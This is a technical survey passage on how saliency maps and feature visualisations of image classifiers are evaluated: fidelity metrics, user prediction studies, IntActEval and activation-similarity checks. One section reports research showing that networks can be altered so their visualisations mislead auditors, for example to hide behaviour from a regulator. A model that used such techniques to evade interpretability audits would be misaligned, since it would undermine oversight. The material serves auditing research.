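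In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether human attention maps could themselves serve as explanations of a model. For classification, they used 144 ImageNet photographs and two networks, ResNet-50 and Xception. The eye-tracking data came from an earlier experiment in which participants either named the object as fast as they could or explained, as if to a young child, why the image belonged to its class. For object detection, which means finding every object of certain kinds in a scene, they used two sets of 160 driving scenes and two networks, YOLO-v5s and Faster R-CNN. Groups of 49 and 27 people searched these scenes for vehicles.

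Liu and colleagues measured plausibility as the similarity between saliency maps and human attention maps, using Pearson correlation and the root-mean-square difference. They measured fidelity with deletion and insertion tests, which they also ran on the human attention maps.

The classification and detection tasks gave opposite results. In classification, the human maps were less faithful to the networks than Grad-CAM maps, although maps from people who were explaining did better than maps from people who were naming. In detection, the human maps scored better than the saliency methods on most insertion tests and on deletion for YOLO, even though the participants knew nothing about the networks. Two of the saliency methods seemed to do better on deletion for Faster R-CNN, but Liu and colleagues distrust that result because the network's fragmented maps distort the score.

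They then built a saliency method with eight adjustable parameters and trained it to match human attention. In classification, its maps became more plausible but, in most cases, slightly less faithful. In detection, the maps became both more plausible and more faithful. For YOLO, the correlation with human attention rose from 0.36 to 0.69 and the insertion area from 0.010 to 0.084.

Liu and colleagues conclude that detection networks and people may use similar features, which existing saliency methods fail to capture. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that smoother maps score better on insertion. Using only the smoothing step of the new method raised YOLO's insertion area to 0.081, almost the full gain, and for Faster R-CNN smoothing alone did slightly better than the full method. Human attention maps, which are also smooth, may do well on insertion because they restore whole vehicles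 instead of scattered fragments. An ordinary blur chosen without human data might have worked as well. Across individual images, similarity to human attention correlated only weakly with insertion (0.18 for YOLO and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN) and had no significant link with deletion.

### Why ratings are weak evidence

Some researchers show people a map and ask whether it is clear, convincing or better than another. But Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot tell whether a map is faithful, so they can judge only whether it matches their expectations.

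*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey that shows this effect. The survey was a master's project by Zofia Frackowiak, and 148 students and research staff completed it. They saw photographs of ten familiar animals, each with up to six explanations of a network's prediction, and chose up to two as the best. The explanations came from three methods, and respondents didn't know which method had produced each one. ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned examples, received 1,045 points. ACE, which looks for recurring visual concepts, received 763, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image, received 643.

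The survey also asked which body parts mattered most for recognising each animal, and preferences followed these expectations. ProtoPNet's scores correlated strongly with the expectation of stripes on tigers and zebras, and ACE's with the expectation of an elephant's trunk. If a respondent expects stripes and prefers a map that highlights them, this shows what the respondent believes about zebras, but the network might be using the grass. People with experience of explanation methods favoured ProtoPNet, while people without it favoured ACE.

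Stefanowski concludes that simple satisfaction questionnaires are not enough, and he bases his practical advice on problems in the project. A pilot study led the team to choose animals that everyone could recognise and whose features they could judge. The three methods' different graphic styles also confused people in the pilot, so Frackowiak redrew all the maps in one style because respondents might otherwise have rated the colours. Stefanowski also recommends borrowing from survey research in psychology and adding questions that help to check the answers.

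These precautions make the ratings more reliable, but the ratings still don't measure understanding. Fresz and colleagues warn that users tend to overestimate how well they understand a model. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, notes that saliency maps have often increased people's reported trust without improving their decisions. She also cites work by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) to show that people can perform worse with the explanation method they rate higher.

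### Testing whether people can predict the model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested people rather than asking for their opinions. Participants studied examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new images. An answer was correct if it matched the classifier's output, even when the classifier misidentified the animal.

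The experiment had three sessions. In each one, a participant first studied five images together with the classifier's prediction for each. They then saw seven new images and chose which of two classes the classifier had picked. Each participant belonged to one of eight groups:

- Six groups saw saliency maps during training, each from a different method.
- The baseline group saw the images and predictions without maps.
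- The control group saw maps that marked visually striking areas and made no use of the classifier.

The control group was included because any overlay might make people pay more attention to the task. Participants saw no maps during the test phase, because a map can reveal the answer. For example, if a method drew a different shape for each class, participants would score perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works. Participants could look back at the five training examples, so the test did not depend heavily on memory.

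Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They excluded anyone who failed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions or a hidden check in each test that repeated a training image. The final analysis covered 723 people, about 30 per group in each of three experiments.

The utility score compares the accuracy of a group that saw maps with the baseline group after K training images:

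utility at K = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

In the first experiment, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent of the time in the three sessions. The baseline group scored 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent. The ratios of the Grad-CAM scores to the baseline scores are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. Grad-CAM's overall utility is 1.34, which is the area under the curve of these ratios, scaled so that the baseline is 1.

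### Where the maps helped

The first experiment used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used two families of leaves that people cannot separate by shape, so participants had to notice veins or edges. The third used a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox experiments, the classifier was wrong on half of the images shown, so anyone who always named the right animal would score 50 per cent.

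| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient⊙input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

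*An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement on the baseline.*

Saliency maps helped people discover the background bias and, to a lesser degree, the leaf features. No method helped with the foxes. Only SmoothGrad had a significant benefit in two experiments. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse methods such as Grad-CAM suit large features such as a background, while plain gradients suit fine ones such as leaf veins.

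They also infer from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, because the control maps scored slightly above the baseline on leaves. Utility scores from different experiments are hard to compare. The baseline group averaged about 75 per cent on leaves, so even perfect predictions would have given a utility of only about 1.33, less than Grad-CAM achieved on the huskies.

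Colin and colleagues found that three fidelity metrics (deletion, insertion and μFidelity) were poor predictors of how much a method helped people. Some of the least useful methods in the first two experiments were among the best on deletion. Each experiment tested only six methods, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but the results do show that a good deletion score is not enough to assume a method will help people.

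Colin and colleagues propose that the fox maps showed *where* the classifier's evidence was but not *what* it was. A map that highlights an ear doesn't show whether its shape, size or colour mattered. To test this, they cut out the highlighted patches and compared those of the two classes using an automatic measure of visual similarity. The fox patches were generally the most alike, scoring 0.378 to 0.410, against 0.241 to 0.309 for the huskies and wolves. However, the leaf patches from Integrated Gradients scored 0.411, and its maps still helped people significantly, so high similarity alone does not make a map useless.

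### What each result allows one to claim

| Measurement | Claim that a good result supports | Claim that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game or IoU | The map highlights the labelled object | The model uses that object |
| Similarity to human attention | The map highlights what people look at during a particular task | People can understand the map |
| Ratings | These people prefer the map in this format | They have learned something true about the model |
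| Prediction, compared with a baseline and a control | The maps taught people something about how this model classifies such images | Every map is accurate |

A poor prediction result does not show whether the maps or their readers were at fault, so it needs a fidelity test beside it.

The size of the benefit varies widely between studies. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants predicted a classifier's outcomes correctly 60.7 per cent of the time with saliency maps and 55.1 per cent without. Müller reviewed 68 experiments and other user studies, 47 of which compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of those 47, 55 per cent found a benefit in at least one comparison, 30 per cent found a harm and 70 per cent found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report several outcomes.

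Saliency maps that help people predict a model may not help them do their own work better. Müller separates tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output, from tasks about the image, such as identifying a bird. Maps helped less often in tasks about the image. In those tasks they usually helped only when the AI was right, whereas in tasks about the AI they usually helped only when it was wrong.

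## Scoring a feature visualisation by the activation it produces

Deletion and insertion tests start from a photograph, which a feature visualisation doesn't have. But a feature visualisation is supposed to activate its unit strongly, and this is easy to check by feeding the image back into the network and measuring the activation. Gathers and colleagues built their scoring method, IntActEval, on this check because they wanted a measure of fidelity that didn't depend on human opinion. Most earlier work had judged feature visualisations by eye.

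### The procedure

IntActEval scores a method of making images, and it uses every intermediate image as well as the final one:

1. Start from an image of random noise, the same for every method under comparison.
2. Update the image 250 times with one method, saving the result of each update.
3. Feed each saved image back into the network and record the activation of the target.
4. Plot the activations against the iteration number and calculate the area under the curve. A larger area counts as higher fidelity.

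The study's target was the average of all activations in the network's last convolutional layer. Gathers and colleagues chose it because it produces distinctive images that combine many high-level features. But the average does not show which channels responded. Four channels with activations of 12, 0, 0 and 0 have the same average as four channels at 3 each, so the results do not show how well an image represents any single unit.

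The study compared plain ascent, which has no regulariser, with four regularised methods. One of these, Gaussian-noise ascent, adds random noise to every pixel at each step. The other three use transformation robustness, frequency penalisation or both.

Gathers and colleagues stopped at 250 iterations because by then the activation on MobileNetV2 was changing by less than 0.1 per cent per step for every method. They do not report this calculation for their other six networks. A change of 0.1 per cent per step can also add up to about 10 per cent over another 100 steps.

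### Why the score uses the whole curve

Gathers and colleagues take the score from the network because human judges are slow and expensive, and often confuse fidelity with plausibility. They include every iteration in the score because a reading at a single point could mislead, and the area is larger for methods that reach a high activation early and maintain it. They start all methods from the same noise so that none benefits from a lucky start.

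The case for using the area is weaker than it looks. Suppose that two methods run for three iterations:

| Iteration | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 11.5 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 9.0 |

The area is calculated as for a deletion curve: 2 + 4.5 + 5 = 11.5 for method A and 0.5 + 2.5 + 6 = 9.0 for method B. Method A scores higher, although method B's final image activates the target 60 per cent more strongly. People will normally see only the final image, so the area ranks the methods in the wrong order for what people see. If both methods held their final level for one more iteration, the areas would be 16.5 and 17.0, and method B would score higher. Over 250 iterations the early steps matter less, but a method whose activation rises quickly can still outscore one that reaches a higher final activation. Gathers and colleagues acknowledge that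 the number of iterations affects the results.

A simple average would discard almost no information that the area keeps, although they argue otherwise. When the steps are equal, the area is the sum of the readings minus half of the first and half of the last, which over 250 steps is almost exactly 250 times the average.

The area therefore partly measures how fast the search works. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) use a similar area for that purpose in *ADAPT*. They optimise text to activate features of a language model, and treat a small area as a sign that a feature is hard to optimise. Speed could matter to someone with little computing power, but the runs in the IntActEval study took only 7.9 seconds on average.

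### Results on seven networks

The seven convolutional networks were AlexNet, DenseNet, EfficientNet, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. Gathers and colleagues took versions already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They made two versions of each network, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, which uses images altered to make the network err. They ran each of five methods ten times on each of the 14 networks, for a total of 700 runs.

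| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gaussian-noise ascent | First on five networks |
| Plain ascent | First on two networks |
| Frequency penalisation | Third overall |
| Transformation robustness | Fourth overall, almost level with third |
| Both regularisers combined | Last overall |

According to one sentence in the paper, the smoother methods scored higher, but this contradicts the paper's charts and conclusions. The ranking of the two middle methods depended on the network. Transformation robustness scored much higher than frequency penalisation on DenseNet, and much lower on SqueezeNet. Gathers and colleagues suggest that each regulariser removes certain textures or shapes, and that this lowers the score more when a network relies on them.

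Adversarial training made no statistically significant difference to the scores, but Gathers and colleagues thought the images from adversarially trained networks looked more plausible. They therefore recommend pairing such a network with plain ascent, which scored about as well as Gaussian-noise ascent and looked less noisy. Readers can't easily check the visual judgement, because the paper's seven galleries comparing the methods all come from networks with standard training, though a separate figure shows both versions of ResNet.

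The recommendation may suit someone still choosing a network, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain one already in use, because an image made from a retrained network explains that network, not the original.

### The lead that plain ascent starts with

Plain ascent maximises the quantity that IntActEval measures. The gradient is the direction in which a small step raises the activation fastest. A regulariser changes that step or alters the image afterwards, which usually makes the image smoother but lowers its activation. In the two-pixel example from the introduction to activation maximisation, a smoothness penalty lowered the final activation from 2 to 0.4. IntActEval would count this as a loss of fidelity, although the penalty was meant to prevent a meaningless pattern.

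The same problem affects an earlier metric by some of the same researchers. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) tested saliency maps by adding a faint copy of the map to the photograph in small steps and recording how quickly the network's accuracy fell. They expected the plain gradient to be the most faithful map because it comes directly from the trained network, and it did perform best. But the test favours the gradient, because it moves the pixels in the direction given by the map, and the gradient is the direction in which small changes affect the output most.

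IntActEval is still useful despite this built-in advantage, because it measures how much each regulariser reduces activation, which researchers could not have known in advance. It is also fairer when it compares two regularised methods, because neither simply maximises the score. The reversal between DenseNet and SqueezeNet is therefore more informative than the fact that plain ascent outscores the smoother methods.

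It is also unclear why Gaussian-noise ascent beat plain ascent on five networks. Gathers and colleagues say that the added noise helps the search explore more images and escape local peaks. Higher contrast is another possible explanation. The method starts from a noise image and adds noise of the same strength 250 times, so the accumulated noise ends up about 16 times (√251) as strong as at the start, unless something limits the pixel values. The published update rule and pseudocode contain no such limit.

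Contrast matters because, in a network without normalisation layers, a wider range of pixel values increases the activations by itself. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) points this out and puts a hard limit on pixel intensity for this reason. Gathers and colleagues say they normalised the size of each update so that no method could gain from larger changes, but this step is also missing from the update rules and the pseudocode. A run that added the noise without following the gradient would show how much of the score came from contrast alone.

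### Activations from different networks

Activations have no fixed unit. One network may have typical activations of 100 and another of 5, even if both recognise things equally well. The scores in the IntActEval study varied so much between networks that Gathers and colleagues had to plot them on a logarithmic scale.

The ranking of methods avoids this problem because it compares methods within each network. The problem still affects the result on adversarial training, because the standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet have different weights, and the same activation can be strong in one and ordinary in the other. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the images are equally faithful, and a difference could come from the scale of the activations alone. Finding no significant difference in ten runs also doesn't establish that the true scores are equal.

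The tester must also decide which number to record. A classifier calculates a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* recommends using the raw score, because a class's probability can rise when the scores of the other classes fall. Suppose a two-class classifier gives an image raw scores of 2 for "husky" and 0 for "wolf", which makes the probability of "husky" 0.88. If a second image gets scores of 1 and −3, the probability rises to 0.98, although the raw score for "husky" has halved.

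### Dividing by the strongest natural activation

A common remedy is to divide the visualisation's activation by the highest activation that real photographs produce in the same unit. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, call this ratio the relative activation. Their method evolves images without using gradients, and they tested it on units in several image classifiers. For a unit trained to detect goldfish, the highest activation from about 1.4 million ImageNet photographs was 40.55, and the optimised image produced 72.42, which gives a relative activation of 1.79. They call any image with a value above 1 a super stimulus, and they found such images in nearly every layer they tested.

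Dividing in this way makes it possible to average over units or networks. Suppose that two methods produce these activations in two networks:

| | Strongest photograph | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| Network 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Average activation | | 56.5 | 49.0 |
| Average relative activation | | 0.85 | 1.25 |

Method C has the higher raw average only because the first network's activations are larger. After division, both networks count equally and method D has the higher average.

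The result depends on how many photographs the tester searches. In a random sample of 10,000 photographs, the goldfish unit's strongest activation was 30.67, and dividing by that would raise the relative activation of the same optimised image from 1.79 to 2.36. Papers that use this measure therefore need to report which photographs they searched and how many. The ratio is also unstable for a unit that hardly any photograph activates, because the divisor is then close to zero.

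Cardoso and colleagues use the same ratio for text, and also rank the optimised text among the 15 strongest dataset examples after removing duplicates. A rank is less sensitive to a single extreme example, but it is the same whether an image's activation is slightly above the best photograph's or double it.

Neither measure removes the built-in advantage of plain ascent. Within one unit, every method's activation is divided by the same number, so the methods' ranking doesn't change. If the strongest photograph in the earlier example produced an activation of 10, the areas of 11.5 and 9.0 would become 38 and 30 per cent of the maximum area of 30, and method A would still score higher.

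### When more activation stops being better

Dividing by the natural maximum also shows how far optimised images can exceed anything in the data. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, an optimised image activated a modelled face area of the brain about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The optimised image matched the area's preferences more strongly than the photograph did, but the paper warns that this does not mean the model treats it as a face in any everyday sense. The comparison used only one portrait, and another photograph might have activated the area more strongly.

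The portrait would be the less faithful explanation under IntActEval. Gathers and colleagues accept this and describe dataset examples as less faithful because they cannot produce such large activations. They add that such examples do not show how a network will handle unfamiliar images. That is a fair point for someone worried about adversarial attacks, which can use strange inputs. But for someone who wants to know what a unit does with ordinary photographs, a photograph that activates it strongly is direct evidence, while a noisy image with twice the activation may be irrelevant. People also predict a unit's responses better from natural exemplars than from optimised images.

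Gathers and colleagues interpret the high scores of noisy images as evidence that the networks learned to use noise when making decisions. The scores don't establish this, because the search looked for whatever raised the activation and could find a pattern that appears in no photograph and so has never influenced a decision about one. To support their interpretation, they would have to show that similar patterns occur in real images and affect how the network classifies them.

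Some evidence from language models suggests that activation is a useful guide. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters, one of them a co-author, to judge optimised texts for 60 features of a language model on a scale from 1 to 5. For a search method that doesn't try to keep the text readable, higher activation went with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.65), and texts that activated the feature more than the best dataset example were mostly easy to interpret. Penalising unreadable text didn't noticeably improve the ratings. However, the raters had already seen a description and examples of each feature, so they were judging whether the text matched a known pattern. The search also had to build its texts from existing words and word fragments, whereas an image search can change every pixel by a tiny amount. Cardoso and colleagues themselves call the ratio a "mere proxy" for human interpretability.

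Zhou and colleagues avoid rewarding extreme activation, arguing that super stimuli can be so unlike typical images that they misrepresent what a feature means. When they compared three ways of generating images for features of a vision model, they adjusted each method until its images activated the feature about as strongly as the four strongest photographs did. Across 100 features, the three methods' average activations were between 15.3 and 16.5. Activation is thus a requirement for every method, and plain ascent would gain nothing by exceeding it.

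The same idea would work with IntActEval if testers capped the relative activation of the final image at 1. An image below the level of the strongest photographs would lose points, and one at double that level would get no extra credit. Many methods would then tie, and researchers would need a different test of fidelity to separate them.

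## Checking that a visualisation reflects how the unit handles natural images

An image can activate a unit without resembling anything that normally activates it. For example, a photograph of a cat activates a cat unit in the last layer of a classifier through earlier channels for fur, ears and paws. An optimised image might produce the same activation through a mixture of channels that no photograph of a cat activates together. IntActEval measures only the target's activation, so it cannot distinguish the two images.

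Geirhos and colleagues therefore set the stricter requirement that a good visualisation of "cat" should activate roughly the same channels throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Their reason is that researchers mostly use feature visualisations to explain how a network handles ordinary images.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

The tester makes three comparisons in every layer. The first, between photographs of the same class, gives the highest similarity that a visualisation could be expected to reach. The second, between photographs of different classes, gives the similarity of unrelated images. The third, between visualisations of a class and photographs of that class, shows where the visualisations fall between those two levels.

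Geirhos and colleagues measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. It is 1 if two images put the activations in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n activations without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an activation's ranks in the two images. An invented layer with five channels shows how it works:

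| Image | Activations of channels 1 to 5 | Σd² | Correlation with the first photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 9, 7, 5, 2, 1 | | |
| Second cat photograph | 7, 8, 5, 1, 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 4, 3, 8, 6, 1 | 16 | 0.2 |
| Cat visualisation | 30, 10, 40, 5, 20 | 14 | 0.3 |

The last step rescales the result so that 1 means "as similar as another cat" and 0 means "as similar as an aeroplane". The visualisation scores (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.17. Its activations are much larger than those of the photographs, but this does not raise its score because the activations are in the wrong order.

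Geirhos and colleagues studied Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet, and made the visualisations with the method of Olah and colleagues. They visualised units in the last layer because each of these stands for one known class, so it is clear which photographs the visualisation should resemble. They estimated that comparing all the validation photographs of different classes in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used ten random classes, ten visualisations of each and a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified.

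### The result for Inception-V1

Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the rescaled similarity was close to 0, meaning that a visualisation was about as similar to photographs of its own class as photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose in the last third. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity led to the same conclusion.

Some of this difference is harmless, because a useful picture of a cat may have unusual colours or edges. But the middle layers include channels that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects, and there a picture of a cat should produce activations similar to those for other cats. The rise in similarity near the last layer is weak evidence that the visualisation and natural images take the same route through the network, because the optimisation targets a unit in the last layer and the activations just before it must therefore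 be ones that activate that unit.

A reviewer asked whether the visualisations failed because they were unlike the training images. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated both baselines using photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs of their class. Unfamiliar subjects therefore don't explain the result. But both collections consist of photographs, and an optimised image may differ from the training images more than these photographs do.

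From this, Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That claim is broad for a test of one network and one visualisation method, and the similarity measure may also be too strict. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position in the image, so an optimised image that repeats a cat's eye across the picture could activate the right channels in the wrong places and score badly. The zero point is also fairly high, because even photographs of a cat and an aeroplane share ordinary lighting and texture, which an optimised image lacks. An optimised image could therefore score 0 despite some similarity that is specific to cats.

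Later evidence nonetheless agrees with the result of the check. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, fed visualisations of ImageNet classes back into five networks and recorded how often each network assigned them to the intended class. Depending on the network, this happened for 16 to 60 per cent of visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues, and for 9 to 66 per cent of those made with MACO, a newer method that fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at a natural level. Images made to activate one class therefore often activated another more strongly. Görgün and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, so the exact figures may depend on how well they tuned the rival methods.

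### Images that pass by design

Natural exemplars pass the check automatically because they are photographs that activate the unit. This biases the check towards them, much as activation scores are biased towards plain gradient ascent.

A photograph that passes this check may still explain very little about the unit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes an SAE feature of an image generator whose dataset examples vary so widely that no shared concept is visible. Images optimised for the feature consistently showed diagonal compositions across random starts. This suggests that optimisation can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in dataset examples. However, a method can also produce the same misleading pattern every time, so confirming the result would require sorting ordinary images by how diagonal their composition is and checking whether the feature's activation increases accordingly.

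The method of Görgün and colleagues produces optimised images that should do well on the check by construction. It adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as in a set of reference photographs, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For each channel, it sorts the activations of the image and of the photographs, and reduces the squared differences between values of the same rank. Activations of 1, 5 and 2 at three positions perfectly match 5, 2 and 1, so the subject can be anywhere in the picture. The method penalises repeating the subject everywhere, because that would produce too many high values. The five networks assigned between 90 and almost 100 per cent of these images to the intended class. But high similarity to photographs in those layers would mainly show that the optimisation had worked, so this method needs a different fidelity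 test.

Geirhos and colleagues give an example of a misleading image that would pass the check. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, and viewers would conclude that the unit detects cows. Passing the check therefore does not establish that a visualisation is good, although the check can still expose a bad one.

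Görgün and colleagues try to deal with such cases by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit. They calculate relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a unit's activation back through the earlier layers. In one of their examples, a channel responded strongly to the background of a photograph but had little relevance to a unit that detects ears. The same weighting would improve the check, which currently counts every channel in a layer whether or not the unit uses it. However, relevance propagation is itself an attribution method, and its scores may be wrong.

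*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) measures how far a visualisation is from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. It calls the result plausibility, although the measure is close to the one Geirhos and colleagues use for fidelity. Someone who took a fidelity score from one paper and a plausibility score from the other could be measuring nearly the same thing twice.

### Networks altered to give misleading pictures

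Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a person with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show something unrelated to what its units normally do. In an altered Inception-V1, visualisations of units in the last layer showed other classes, or an arbitrary image such as the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A different alteration gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation, with no loss of accuracy. Adversarial training did not prevent such alterations, and accuracy in an adversarially trained network fell only from 63.9 to 63.8 per cent.

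This problem would not show up in activation scores. The misleading picture does activate the altered unit, so IntActEval would rate it as faithful, even though the unit responds to something else in every photograph. Dividing by the strongest natural activation or applying a cap would not help, because the score would still depend only on how strongly the unit responds. Comparing activations layer by layer would probably reveal the mismatch, since the *Mona Lisa* has little in common with photographs of feathers.

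Geirhos and colleagues present these alterations as a proof of concept and doubt that the scenario will often be realistic. The clearest risk is in auditing, where a company might want to hide part of a model's behaviour from a regulator. Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on feature visualisations and recommend that other researchers use the visualisations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them. Adding natural exemplars is sensible but not a complete defence, because Nanfack and colleagues (2024) showed that exemplars can be manipulated too.

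### How little a maximum reveals

The theoretical part of the paper is about whether better optimisation could solve the problem. In its setup, a perfect method gives the viewer the exact images that activate the unit most and least, along with both activation values. The viewer then has to predict the unit's activation for any other image.

Suppose that the whole input is one number, x, between 0 and 1, and that two units have these activations:

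- Wide peak: a(x) = 1 − 1.25·|x − 0.8|
- Narrow peak: a(x) = max(0, 1 − 100·|x − 0.8|)

Both units reach their maximum activation of 1 at x = 0.8 and have an activation of 0 at x = 0, so the viewer gets the same two images and the same two values for each unit. But at x = 0.6, the first unit's activation is 0.75 and the second's is 0. If all ordinary photographs had values of x below 0.7, the second unit would never respond to any of them, and its visualisation would show an input that never occurs in practice.

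Geirhos and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. For almost any unit, they can construct two others with the same maximum and minimum. Halfway between these two points, one of the constructed units is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum. A viewer who always guesses the middle value is never wrong by more than half the range, and no way of reading the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. The viewer also can't be sure whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

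Knowing more about the unit helps only if the knowledge is very restrictive:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Whether the maximum and minimum reveal the rest |
|---|---|
| It has the same activation for every input | Yes |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes, because two points determine a line |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs | Not in general |
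| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No, though the guaranteed error may be smaller |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No |

A limit on the slope helps because it rules out narrow peaks. In the example, a viewer who knew the slope never exceeded 1.25 could work out that the activation climbs in a straight line from x = 0 to x = 0.8. With a limit of 2.5, the unit could stay at 0 until x = 0.4 and then climb, or reach 1 by x = 0.4 and stay there, so the viewer would be no better off than before.

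Even when units are weighted sums, they can share the same maximum and minimum but respond differently to other images. The two-pixel unit used earlier to explain activation maximisation, a = 2x₁ − 2x₂, has its maximum of 2 at (1, 0) and its minimum of −2 at (0, 1). Two other units reach the same values at those points: 4x₁ − 2, which doesn't depend on the second pixel, and 2 − 4x₂, which doesn't depend on the first. When both pixels are white, the three units have activations of 0, 2 and −2 respectively.

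General networks don't meet any of the helpful conditions. Many of them compute piecewise linear functions, and a large enough network of this kind can represent any such function, including one with a narrow peak. Adversarial examples also show that slopes can be steep, since they differ only slightly from ordinary images but change the network's output.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often trained networks have misleading peaks. Geirhos and colleagues point out that training could easily produce simple functions like their counterexamples, but they leave the frequency as an open question. They tested one prediction of the theory, that people should find simpler units easier to interpret. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people did better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the optimisation (the correlation between the angle of change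 and people's scores was −0.36). A second measure of simplicity showed no relationship, and they call the evidence preliminary.

Zhou and colleagues found a feature of DINOv3, a vision model, for which the images at maximum activation were unrepresentative. They generated images for the feature at increasing levels of activation. At low levels the images showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, usually without a clear ball. At high levels they always contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied. Someone who saw only the strongest images would miss the feature's response to the court. Natural exemplars taken only from the top of the activation range have the same problem, so a selection from several levels would be more informative.

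### Details supplied by a generator

With a learned prior, some details of a visualisation may come from the generator instead of the network under study. In the method of Zhou and colleagues, the probability of generating an image x is proportional to

p(x)·exp(β·a(x))

where p(x) is the probability of the image according to the generator, a(x) is the activation of the feature, and β sets how strongly the activation counts.

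Suppose that the generator can make only two images, a cow on grass and bare grass, and that it assigns the cow image nine times the probability of the other. Both images equally activate the unit that responds only to grass, so the second factor is the same for both. Nine pictures out of ten will therefore show a cow because of the generator's probabilities, however large β is, although only the grass activates the unit.

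Ordinary regularisers have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues note that subtracting a smoothness penalty from the activation is equivalent to assuming that smooth images are more probable. But a generator can add a whole animal to a picture, which a smoothness penalty can't do because it only blurs.

Zhou and colleagues also steered images for one feature towards a text description of a great white shark, while keeping the feature's activation almost constant, between 16.1 and 17.7. The content of the images changed markedly as they increased the steering. They use this result to argue against methods that add an outside objective, such as matching a text prompt. The same reasoning applies to the generator in their own method, which they accept may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that affect the model.

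In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced their generator, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on 70,000 images of faces. One automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed (6.78 to 6.74). They infer that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. But quality scores are a poor way to study this distortion, because they don't show which details changed. *Sparks of Explainability* adds that learned priors inevitably improve realism scores, because they force every image to look natural.

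A better control is to compare the visualisations with images that the same generator produces without being steered towards the feature. Zhou and colleagues did this with sets of 2,000 images, using a standard measure of the distance between sets. The feature clearly influenced the images, since two unsteered sets were 0.3 apart, while steering increased the distance to 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2 and to 64.7 at an average of 16.2.

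This control would still not show whether the cow came from the generator. Few unsteered images would contain cows, because most would not show a field, so the cows in the steered images would look like an effect of the unit. A more direct test is to remove the cow from a finished visualisation and measure the activation again. If the activation falls from 16 to 15.9, the cow came from the generator, but if it falls to 5, the unit responds to cows. As in other deletion tests, the fill itself can change the activation, so the tester should replace the cow with more grass instead of a flat colour.

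## Testing what people learn from a feature visualisation

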